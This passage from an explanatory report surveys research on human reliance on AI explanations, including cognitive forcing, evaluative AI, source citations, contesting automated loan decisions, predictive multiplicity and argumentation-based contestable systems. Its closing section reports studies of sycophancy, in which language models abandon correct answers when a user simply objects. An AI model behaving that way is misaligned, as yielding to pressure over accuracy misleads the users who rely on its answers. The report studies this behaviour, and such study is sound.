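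In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table shows how well participants chose which ingredient to remove.

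| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than those who had no AI. It also didn't improve accuracy across all questions. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. With forcing, people apparently rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones. When the researchers graded the whole answer, including the replacement, over-reliance was 30% with immediate explanations and 26% with forcing, which was not a significant difference.

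Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but forcing made no significant difference to how much they trusted the system or wanted to use it often (an average of 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without). People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

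The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy mental effort, which psychologists call "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

More recent evidence on forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can make people defer to AI more. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people judged each application before they saw the AI's advice, but still often gave up correct answers. The experiment had no group that skipped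 the first judgement, so we can't tell whether deciding first helped at all.

### Evidence for more than one answer

Forcing designs still end with a recommendation that people can accept without thinking. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes **evaluative AI**, which doesn't have to recommend anything. It can help the user rule out unlikely options or think of new ones. The user then picks a possible answer and asks for the evidence for and against it.

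Suppose the officer is considering an applicant with a 90% payment rate and six loans, whose score of 49 on the card formula would mean refusal. An evaluative system would show him that her payment rate counts toward approval (+5) and her loans count against it (−16), and leave the decision to him.

Fok and Weld use mazes to illustrate why evidence about the alternatives might help. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the shortest path to one exit doesn't answer it, because another exit might be closer. Someone who sees the shortest paths to all three can compare them. Fok and Weld expect that showing all three paths would improve decisions and that showing only one would not, but they haven't tested this.

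Two experiments on evaluative AI reached different results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared evaluative AI with ordinary recommendations and with explanations that came without a recommendation. People who used evaluative AI made better decisions than either of the other groups, as measured by the Brier score, which penalizes confident wrong answers. They over-relied on the AI less than people who got recommendations, and took about as long. People who saw only explanations often ignored the evidence and decided from the raw facts of the case, because they found the evidence hard to interpret.

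*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. In this experiment, the system showed evidence only when participants asked for it, and they made limited use of it. The extra effort of asking may be why, but the two experiments differed in other ways too.

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, propose building explanations for questioning a model instead of justifying its output. They contrast explanations that help customers or patients trust or contest a decision with those that help experts find faults in a model. They argue that researchers have neglected explanations for experts and that many ordinary users may not want to decipher explanations.

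The effort that checking takes supports part of this argument. An audit can be worth days of work because finding a fault in the scoring system may help thousands of applicants, while an officer who finds a mistake in one file helps only one. But Biecek and Samek offer no user test of their proposal, and it doesn't help an applicant whose own file contains an error, because the audit could find that the system works perfectly while the lender still has her down for five loans.

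### Sources and citations

Language models increasingly cite sources, which should make their answers easier to check, but many people don't look at the sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked 308 people who answered questions with a language model's help. Each person had four tasks in which the model's response included links to sources. In these tasks, 189 people never clicked a link, and only 45 clicked one every time. Overall, people clicked a link in about a quarter of the tasks.

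The potential benefit of checking was large. Without sources, people answered 72.7% of questions correctly when the model was right and 19.5% when it was wrong. With sources, they were more accurate when they clicked (60.1%) than when they didn't. But the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so clicking may not explain all of the difference.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. For each claim, it gave a verdict, a certainty score and two documents of evidence that people could open with a click. Participants could accept the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group got no explanation, a second got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

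This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The share was 83% in the group with no written explanation, 57% in the group with an explanation of the verdict, and 55% in the group with an explanation of the certainty. Many people seem to have treated an explanation as a substitute for the evidence, although it came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

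Opening fewer documents didn't clearly lead to worse decisions. People accepted 35.5% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the certainty, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Some participants said they spotted mistakes in the AI's logic by reading its explanation. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence made people more critical, but every group had that access, so the experiment didn't test this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same study as a chapter, so it isn't a replication.

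The difference from Kim and colleagues' results fits the idea that people check more when checking is easy, but the studies differed in more than the number of clicks. Warren and colleagues specifically asked participants to judge whether to use a verdict. In a pilot that instead asked whether each claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The main study also hid where the documents came from and told participants to consider them reasonably reliable. Some tried to judge the sources anyway, and took statistics as a sign of credibility. Readers therefore have to assess the evidence as well as open it.

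A citation can also show how a system calculated a figure. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses visits to an online shop. In one example, it reports that 31.3% of mobile users in South Africa leave between adding an item to their cart and starting to pay. Hovering over the figure opens a panel that shows the calculation. Of these users, 67.3% added an item and 36% went on to the checkout, a difference of 31.3 points. A manager who thought that 31.3% of people with an item in their cart leave would be wrong, because that share is about 47%.

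The researchers ran two experiments with 90 people each, all of whom did some data analysis at work. Participants rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). They saw the statements alone, with the computer code behind them, or with the citation panel. In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong.

| Average accuracy rating | No explanation | Code | Citation panel |
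|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, correct statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Experiment 2, correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Experiment 2, wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The result for wrong statements is less impressive than it looks because the citation panel had already marked every error in red, and participants only had to believe the marking. The code had no such marks, so the comparison doesn't show that citations alone are better than code for finding errors. In practice, the red marks would come from a second AI system, which could miss an error or flag a correct statement, and the experiment tested neither case. The panel was also always open, so the study doesn't show how many people would have hovered over a figure to see it.

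A contradiction within the model's response can also prompt doubt, and readers can spot it without looking anything up. In Kim and colleagues' study, people relied less on the model's wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent. The inconsistencies arose naturally and none appeared in correct responses, so it is unknown whether an inconsistency would also make people rely less on a correct answer.

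### Rejecting good output

People who look harder for mistakes may also reject correct output, so more checking isn't always better. The simple rule at the start of this section ignores that risk and assumes that a check catches every error. Suppose 10 of 100 refusals rest on a mistake. The officer spends 1 minute checking each refusal and catches 8 of the mistakes, which saves 160 minutes. But he also wrongly doubts 9 of the 90 sound refusals and spends 15 minutes redoing each one, or 135 minutes in total. Including the 100 minutes of checking, he loses 75 minutes compared with accepting everything. If he wrongly doubted only 3, he would save 15 minutes.

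Fok and Weld point out that an AI may be right for the wrong reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject the right answer. Even someone who avoids this mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time. Similarly, in Morrison and colleagues' bird experiment, wrong photographs made non-experts less likely to switch to the AI's correct answer.

The objection applies most strongly to designs that make people generally more hesitant. A 30-second delay is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, and Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs seem to have led people to miss some correct answers. Evidence about the particular case can help people both reject wrong advice and accept correct advice. In *From Evidence to Decision*, evaluative AI reduced over-reliance compared with recommendations and wrongful rejection compared with explanations alone. The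 officer's credit record can also help in either case, since it may show that the applicant closed three loans or confirm that she has all five.

What people can do with their doubts also matters. Warren and colleagues' participants declined to use 27% of the correct verdicts. Some may have thought the AI was wrong, but declining a verdict only meant that the claim would get more research, so a mistaken doubt would waste some time. If the officer could only accept or overturn a refusal, the same doubt could lead him to approve someone who can't repay.

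## When does an explanation give grounds to overturn a decision?

A loan officer can reopen a file because of a doubt, but he needs evidence to reverse a refusal. An applicant who asks for a reversal is contesting the decision, not seeking recourse. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) explain that recourse aims to change a future decision, while contestation aims to change a past one.

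The two goals call for different information. A counterfactual about an applicant's age or race is no use to her for recourse, because she can't change either, but it may be what she needs to show discrimination. Recourse can also leave a mistake in place. If the lender still lists three loans that the card applicant has closed, she could get the card by raising her payment rate to 84%, but she would be making up for the lender's mistake. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) objects that this approach shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from a system's designers to the people it affects.

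How much evidence a person needs depends on whether she wants a decision reviewed or overturned. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed for each, and define contestability by the weaker standard for review, a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly apply the stronger one, and ask what would require a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. Others use the term more loosely. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed responses to a discussion paper on AI and found no consensus about what contestability is, though most responses called for the same process as for human decisions.

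### Errors about her and errors near her

We can apply Freiesleben and colleagues' framework to the card lender by treating the score as an estimated percentage chance of repaying. The applicant's estimated chance is 38%, and she needs 50%. The framework adds two weaker levels to normatively and epistemically incorrect decisions, and these levels also cover people whose data are close to hers.

| Level | What has gone wrong |
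|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't fit what she would actually have done |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't fit her true chance of repaying, given her true data |
| Somewhere contestability | The system makes an epistemically incorrect decision about her or someone similar |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The system's estimate is wrong for her or someone similar |

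Only the first two levels give her grounds for overturning the decision. She usually can't use the first, because nobody knows at the time of the decision whether she will repay.

If her data are correct, each of the other three implies the next. An epistemically incorrect decision about her is also an incorrect decision among cases like hers, and the system can't make an incorrect decision without a wrong estimate. The reverse doesn't hold, since the system can be wrong about a similar applicant and right about her. The implications can also fail if her file is wrong, because the lender's model could be perfect for everyone and still refuse her over a file that wrongly lists five loans.

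### The appeal to intuition

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would provide evidence for challenging decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) suggested in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that counterfactuals could help people contest decisions. Selbst and Barocas describe how explanations are supposed to expose a bad basis for decisions. The explanation shows what the model relies on, and the reader judges by intuition whether that makes sense.

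Explanations have exposed flawed models in two well-known cases. One model, trained on hospital records, had learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, which any doctor would find absurd. LIME showed that another model was telling wolves from huskies mainly by the snow in the background.

Selbst and Barocas think these cases are misleading because the flaw was so easy to recognize. Often a model finds a pattern that is neither obviously right nor obviously wrong. They cite a finding that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Rejecting every pattern that people can't explain would discard some true ones, and accepting every pattern without an obvious flaw would let some bad ones through. Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers also document how they built the model and why. They add that the only example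 of a successful challenge in Wachter and colleagues' paper involved inaccurate or missing data, which has little to do with the model's reasoning.

Even the asthma case doesn't fit the applicant's situation well. Patients with asthma in the records did survive more often, because they came to hospital earlier and got faster treatment. The model's estimates may therefore have been accurate for patients who received the usual care, but using them to decide who needed that care was dangerous. The clash with intuition revealed this danger, but it didn't show that the estimate for any particular patient was wrong.

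### What a clash with intuition proves

Freiesleben and colleagues examined three common intuitions, each paired with a type of explanation that could conflict with it. They assumed each intuition was correct and asked what a conflict would then prove.

The first intuition is that similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual can conflict with this intuition by showing that a tiny change would have reversed the outcome. In one counterexample, restated in terms of credit, a lender looks only at payment rates, and an applicant's true chance of repaying equals her payment rate. For rates up to 50%, the lender's model estimates twice the true chance.

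| Payment rate | True chance | Estimate | Actual decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 26% | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant with a rate of 20% learns that she would have got the card with a rate of 26%. She rightly objects that six percentage points can't make the difference between a good borrower and a bad one. One of the two decisions must therefore be wrong, and in this case it is the approval at 26%. To overturn her refusal, she would also have to show that the approval was correct.

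The intuition that a counterfactual is unfair is also often wrong. Any cut-off separates people who are nearly identical, such as card applicants who score 49 and 50, so even a perfect model will produce some counterfactuals that look unfair.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a stranger case in a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. Their model refused someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a better risk, so one of the two decisions is clearly wrong, although it could again be the approval. The case shows that such conflicts can occur, but not that they are common, because the researchers chose the closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants and deliberately overfitted the model. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the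 time.

LIME can conflict with the intuition that a good feature shouldn't count against anyone. This happens when payment rate gets a negative weight in LIME's linear model. Suppose that as payment rates rise from 10% to 30%, a model's estimates fall from 40% to 20%, while the true chance rises from 10% to 30%. Nearly all the estimates are wrong, and LIME correctly gives payment rate a negative weight. But every estimate and every true chance is below 50%, so all the refusals are correct. If LIME fits the model well, a conflict therefore proves that an estimate is wrong somewhere, but not that the decision is wrong. If LIME fits the model poorly, the conflict doesn't prove that any estimate is wrong, because the negative weight could be LIME's own error.

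The third method, Anchors, finds conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision for cases like the applicant's. For example, it might find that the lender refuses nearly everyone like her who has five or more loans. This would conflict with the intuition that a high salary is enough for approval. If the intuition is correct, the model is wrong about people who have both the loans and the salary, but the applicant may not be one of them.

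If she has the high salary, and a high salary is always enough for approval, then refusing her was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample for Anchors concerns a person who falls just outside the intuitive rule, so it doesn't cover this case. But she could make this argument without the anchor, and she would have to prove that a high salary is always enough. That would be hard because large debts can outweigh a high salary.

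### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal, none of which is a standard explanation. One comes from other models the lender could have used. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices could produce a model that is just as accurate overall but approves different people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun studied this problem, which they call **predictive multiplicity**, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) asks how anyone could justify denying a prisoner parole based on one model when an equally good model would support his release.

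To measure the disagreement, the lender retrains its model many times with different choices and counts how many of the resulting models would approve the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants the result. The lender should draw the models at random, without looking at the applicant's data, so that it can't pick ones that agree with its decision.

They then prove a lower bound on the chance of error:

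chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

Suppose that 30 of 100 equally good models approve the card applicant and 70 refuse her. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is correct, so a randomly drawn model has an estimated chance of at least 0.3 of being wrong about her. This estimate tends to be too low when the lender trains only a few models. With two models and a true split of 30 to 70, it would average 0.21.

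The theorem assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. Even under those assumptions, the 30% bound describes the chance of error before anyone knows which model the lender drew. It doesn't show that a refusal already issued has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusing her is correct, the models that are wrong about her are the 30 that approve, and the lender didn't use one of those.

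To see how much this matters, imagine 1,000 applicants with the same 30–70 split, of whom only 100 should be approved. The lender draws a model at random for each person:

| | Should be approved | Should be refused | Share of decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30 | 270 | 90% |
| Refused | 70 | 630 | 10% |

Of the 1,000 decisions, 340 are wrong, which satisfies the bound. But most of the mistakes are approvals, which nobody will contest, and only 10% of the refusals are wrong. The chance that a refusal is wrong depends on how many people with this split deserve approval, and the theorem doesn't provide that figure.

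Freiesleben and colleagues' paper comes closest to a reply with its premise that all the models have an equal claim to the truth. If that means each model is equally likely to be right about the applicant, then her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. But equal likelihood is a further assumption, and it may be false, because all the models learned from the same data and could share the same mistake.

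The assumption also makes the lower bound the wrong figure to give her. If 70 models approved her and 30 refused, the bound would still be 0.3, but the refusal would have a 70% chance of being wrong. A lender should therefore disclose the share of models that approve her.

The meaning of a split also depends on the estimates behind it. If the models all put her chance of repaying between 48% and 51%, she is a borderline case, and a second look at the same facts is unlikely to settle it. If they range from 20% to 80%, the lender has little useful data on people like her, and more information could help a lot.

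In experiments on artificial data, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that disagreement was more common for unusual cases near the cut-off and for minority groups. The paper suggests that people who know about a conflict could decline to use the prediction or pass the case to a human expert. That seems the right response to a 30–70 split, which meets Huang and Grote's standard for a review but doesn't show that the refusal should be overturned.

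A lender could also try to remove the disagreement between two models. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) shows how to update them until they roughly agree on the predictions and the best action for each person. The applicant could then no longer point to a model that disagrees, but the two models could still agree on a wrong decision.

### Wrong data

An error in the file gives her a much better case. The lender may have an old employment status, a duplicate entry in a credit history or the court record of someone with the same name. If she proves that she has two open loans, and the system approves her with two, she should have the card by the lender's own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof assumes that the model makes epistemically correct decisions when its data are right. That is a strong assumption, but a lender could dispute it only by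 questioning the system it relies on.

An error is grounds to overturn a decision only if correcting it changes the outcome. If the applicant had closed only one of the five loans, she would score 42, and the refusal would stand. Corrections can also work against her. With two loans she scores exactly 50, so if the review also found that her payment rate was 58% instead of 60%, she would score 49.

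An explanation may reveal the error, but only by luck. If the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the card with two loans, she will see that something is wrong, because she already has two. If the lender instead gives her the equally correct counterfactual about a payment rate of 84%, she will learn nothing about the loans. Huang and Grote make the same point with a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that the bank should simply ask applicants to confirm their data.

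Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to show people the data used in the decision and give them **what-if access**, which lets them run the system on a limited number of alternative inputs. They argue that European law may already give people some rights to such evidence. Huang and Grote propose a similar arrangement in which people can test their own counterfactuals, which would make it harder for a lender to show only the ones that suit it. With this access, the woman whose bank didn't tell her about the role of her gender could have tested whether it would have approved her as a man.

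The lender has to limit the number of queries because the answers can reveal the model or other people's private information. If the lender returned the scores, someone could work out the whole card formula from three well-chosen queries. Working out a neural network would take many more, but a competitor could send them through many applicants.

People who can make only a few queries have to decide what to test, and they may not know which facts about themselves matter. Huang and Grote suggest having case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge help them. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and that people who understand a system can learn to game it, which may mostly benefit those who are already privileged.

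### Facts the system did not consider

The applicant's data may be correct but incomplete. Suppose she missed most of her payments during a long illness and has paid every bill since she recovered. The formula uses only her overall payment rate, so it can't take this into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact **overruling evidence** if adding it to the existing data would change the epistemically correct decision. They compare it to the early drafts and handwritten notes that a student produces when accused of cheating.

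For this kind of evidence, the lender has to accept and consider new information, which goes beyond disclosure. The applicant also has to explain why her recovery raises her chance of repaying from 38% to at least 50%, and the lender usually has no model for checking this. Freiesleben and colleagues expect such cases to end in negotiation.

Explanations can help people find the facts they need to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan called Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. A counterfactual shows that the model would not have given him this rating if he ate meat. This pattern makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual shows him which part of the prediction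 to challenge, but his grounds for overturning it come from his diagnosis. He also has to know enough about iron and thalassemia to see the connection.

Freiesleben and colleagues support hearing such evidence with a theorem that a lender with the best possible predictions will make no more normatively incorrect decisions on average if it considers additional facts. The proof works for an approval cut-off of 50%, but the result can fail at other cut-offs. For example, a lender that requires a 90% chance of repayment would approve all of 100 applicants who each seem to have a 91% chance, and nine would default on average. If new facts reveal that half of them have a 97% chance and the other half 85%, the lender will refuse the second group, of whom 42.5 on average would have repaid, and an average of 1.5 people in the first group will default. The expected number of wrong decisions therefore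 rises from 9 to 44.

The lender is still better off by its own standards. A 90% cut-off makes sense if a default costs it nine times as much as turning away a good customer, and at that ratio its expected losses fall from 81 units to 56. The lender's costs therefore justify considering more evidence, but an applicant can't assume it will lead to fewer wrongful refusals.

The theorem also assumes that the lender has the extra facts about everyone. In an appeal, people choose what to submit, and few will mention a fact that makes them look worse. The lender then has to judge how much weight to give a selectively favourable account.

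### Disputes about the lender's standards

All three kinds of evidence show whether a decision meets standards the lender already accepts, so they can't settle the disputes about those standards that Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. The researchers do note that society's biases can affect the data. If discrimination has made it harder for some people to repay, their true chance of repaying may be lower, and a refusal can be based on an accurate estimate of that chance and still be unjust.

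In disputes about discrimination, an explanation can be much stronger evidence. A rejected job applicant might learn that he would have got an interview if he had been white and everything else had been the same. Huang and Grote think that this alone may be enough to contest the decision. He doesn't have to prove that he would have done the job well, because his complaint is about the reason for the rejection. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues' theorems, which concern whether a decision is accurate.

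Race also doesn't have to be the main reason for the decision or the smallest change that would have reversed it. The same applicant might have got an interview with one more year of experience, but Huang and Grote argue that he could still rely on the counterfactual about race.

But he may have trouble getting that counterfactual. A system might treat him the same if he were white or if he were a woman, but differently if he were a white woman, so testing each characteristic separately would miss the problem. Ten characteristics with two possible values each produce 1,023 combinations to test. Other cases need evidence from outside the model. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who was turned down for low-skill jobs after personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he would have gotten an interview with different test results. He would still have to show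 that the results reflected his condition and that the condition didn't affect his work.

Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that the lender and the applicant want the same thing, since a lender wants to approve people who will repay. But an applicant who won't repay also wants the card, and a lender may prefer to hide a mistake that could make it liable. Freiesleben and colleagues don't settle who should provide the evidence or who should mediate when interests conflict. Huang and Grote treat contestation as adversarial from the start, which is one reason they want applicants to choose the queries.

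Pamuk goes further in *Beyond Transparency*, arguing that explaining individual decisions leaves people unable to challenge the terms of the system. She imagines a child-protection algorithm that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as moving to a new home or getting mental-health treatment. They could follow the advice without learning why it should matter. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system to the public, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that people have settled politically. Such a justification would give the card applicant and other borrowers a way to dispute whether a lender should count a furniture loan the same as a mortgage, though it wouldn't show whether refusing her was a mistake.

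## How can a system answer a user's objection?

A loan applicant can have good grounds for reversing a decision but no way to get the lender's system to consider them. Most explanation methods produce a single message and can't process a reply. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) say that for a decision to be contestable, the system has to explain it, exchange messages with the person who objects, and correct whatever she successfully challenges. The person has to give the grounds for her objection.

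One example is a lender that lends only to people who are continuously employed, which it defines as having a job and having taken no career breaks. Suppose it refuses a woman who took parental leave. Attributions would show her that career breaks counted against her. The lender's rules would also show her why, so she could object that its definition of continuous employment penalizes parents. The lender could then add an exception for parental leave.

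### Decisions built from arguments

Leofante and colleagues argue that **computational argumentation** is the best basis for systems that answer users' objections. In this branch of AI, a system represents information as arguments that support or attack one another, and calculates which conclusions to accept. A user can attack one argument and see how the conclusion changes.

One rule for the calculation is DF-QuAD, which gives every argument a starting strength between 0 and 1. It first combines all the arguments that support a conclusion, and separately all those that attack it:

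combined strength = 1 − (1 − first strength) × (1 − second strength) × …

Two attackers with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, have a combined strength of 0.8. The rule then adjusts the conclusion's own starting strength:

- If support is stronger: start + (1 − start) × (support − attack)
- If attack is stronger: start − start × (attack − support)

If the two sides are equal, the starting strength stands.

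Suppose a lender uses this rule and approves an application when "approve" ends up above 0.5. For one applicant, "approve" starts at 0.5. Her steady job supports it with a strength of 0.5, and a court record of an unpaid debt attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The lender refuses her, but she shows that the record belongs to someone else with the same name. The lender adds her evidence as an attack on the record, with a strength of 0.9.

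| | Before her objection | After her objection |
|---|---|---|
| Court record | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06 |
| Approve | 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.45 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.06) = 0.72 |

She can see which argument her evidence weakened and that this was enough to reverse the refusal.

However, a much weaker objection would also have been enough. The court record only has to fall below 0.5, which it does if the strength of her evidence is more than about 0.17. The record should count in full if it belongs to her and not at all if it doesn't, but DF-QuAD makes it count a little less whenever someone casts some doubt on it. A lender that wants proof before reversing a decision would have to add that requirement separately.

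### Where the strengths come from

The strengths in this example are invented, but a real system needs a way to set them. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, then rates how convincing each one is. Some versions add further arguments about those two. The system then uses DF-QuAD to calculate the claim's final strength and labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

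The claim also needs a starting strength, either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence that the claim is true. On medical claims, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time when it started from its own confidence and 74% when it started from 0.5, compared with 85% for an ordinary chain of thought. With one argument on each side, starting from the model's confidence gave better results than starting from 0.5 in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. Much of the system's accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's initial confidence, which the arguments don't explain.

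Freedman and colleagues call the explanations faithful because the arguments and their strengths fully determine the answer. This is true of the calculation, but the explanations don't show why the model rated an argument at 0.9 rather than 0.5. The user can still dispute the rating. In one of their examples, the system wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a strength of 0.9. Lowering the strength to 0.5, on the grounds that the argument was fallacious, changed the label to true.

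They also prove that, under DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument for a conclusion never makes the conclusion weaker, and strengthening one against it never makes it stronger. The applicant's evidence counts as an argument for approval because it attacks an argument against approval. They say in the introduction that such a change will have a measurable effect, but under the theorem it may have none. For example, if the applicant's file also contained an attacker of "approve" with a strength of 1, the combined attack would be 1 however weak the court record became, and "approve" would stay at 0.25. They mention another rule that gives a stronger guarantee.

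The theorem also applies to bad objections. If the applicant could lower the court record's strength from 0.6 to 0.4 just because she disliked it, the strength of "approve" would rise to 0.55 and she would get the card. The lender therefore can't let her set the strengths, but it also has an interest in the outcome, so she needs a way to contest the strengths it sets.

The arguments must also be the basis of the decision. If the lender uses a neural network and builds the arguments afterwards to describe it, defeating one of them changes the description but not the network. Leofante and colleagues accept that contesting works only if explanations are faithful. Their position paper leaves evidence and complete systems to future work. Freedman and colleagues only planned to test their system with people.

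*Humans in the contestability loop* suggests what people might want from such a system. It describes interfaces for social counsellors, who help clients contest administrative decisions. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring a model's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how clients might feel when reading them. The study found that human intervention remained crucial. A diagram showing arguments and their strengths would meet only some of these needs.

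### Letting users correct the reasons

In **explanatory debugging**, the user corrects the reasons a program gives for a prediction, and the program changes how it makes future predictions. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as the first framework to use explanations explicitly in this kind of interactive training. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested it in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015) with EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball.

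EluciDebug predicts which folder a message belongs in from the message's words and the number of messages already in each folder. It shows the user every word it uses, with a bar for how strongly the word points to each folder. The user can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down. Dragging a bar up has the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word to that folder. Suppose "Canadian" makes up 5 of the 100 words counted for hockey. Ten imaginary occurrences would raise its share from 5% to about 14%, so the program would be more likely to file a message containing the word under hockey. As the user files more messages, the program increases the imaginary count in proportion, so that new data doesn't outweigh the correction.

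The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a classifier that had learned from only ten messages. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations that only let them put messages in the right folder. The table gives each classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses messages on a topic or includes wrong ones.

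| Average | EluciDebug | Filing messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages filed by the user | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the words used in the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 when retrained on all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score for understanding the program (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Correcting reasons was more efficient, since each action by an EluciDebug user improved the classifier about twice as much during the session as an action by someone who only filed messages. But the people who only filed messages produced so many examples that their classifiers did better once the researchers retrained them on every word. Kulesza and colleagues suggest combining the two methods where examples are easy to label.

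The result for understanding is less impressive than it looks, because the EluciDebug group had a list of important words during the test, like the one in the program, and the other group didn't. Most of the difference came from questions about less obvious words, where the list would have helped. On questions about the number of messages in each folder, the EluciDebug group averaged 1.8 points out of 8 and the other group 0.6, and most people in both groups got none right. People can therefore improve a program by correcting its reasons without understanding everything that affects its predictions.

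Users' corrections can also make a program's predictions worse. One of Kulesza and colleagues' principles is to "always honor user feedback", because people stop giving feedback if the program seems to ignore it. They recognize the risk of harmful corrections, so EluciDebug has an unlimited undo button, but this only helps someone who notices the mistake. A user who is sure that "Toronto" means hockey may teach the program to misfile messages about the city's baseball team. The program will then show "Toronto" as strong evidence for hockey. This explanation is faithful to the new model, and it will look right to the user because it reflects his own correction.

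An email user is the authority on where his messages belong and suffers most from any mistake. A credit applicant doesn't have that authority over a lender's model. If she could delete open loans from the card formula, she would score 50 and get the card, but so would someone with the same payment rate and ten loans. Correcting the number of loans in her own file would also get her the card, without changing anyone else's score. If a lender lets an objection change its model, it should first test the new version on past borrowers, since it knows whether they repaid.

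### Asking a language model to reconsider

A chatbot accepts objections in ordinary language, but it may change its answer whether or not the objection is valid. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy **sycophancy**, and usually measure it by how often the model abandons a right answer. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) also measures how often the same objection leads a model to correct a wrong answer.

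Lee gave four small open models multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, one covering many academic subjects and one covering school science. After each answer, Lee responded with the same user message, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply before choosing its final answer. Lee varied the maximum length of this reply in tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows some of the results.

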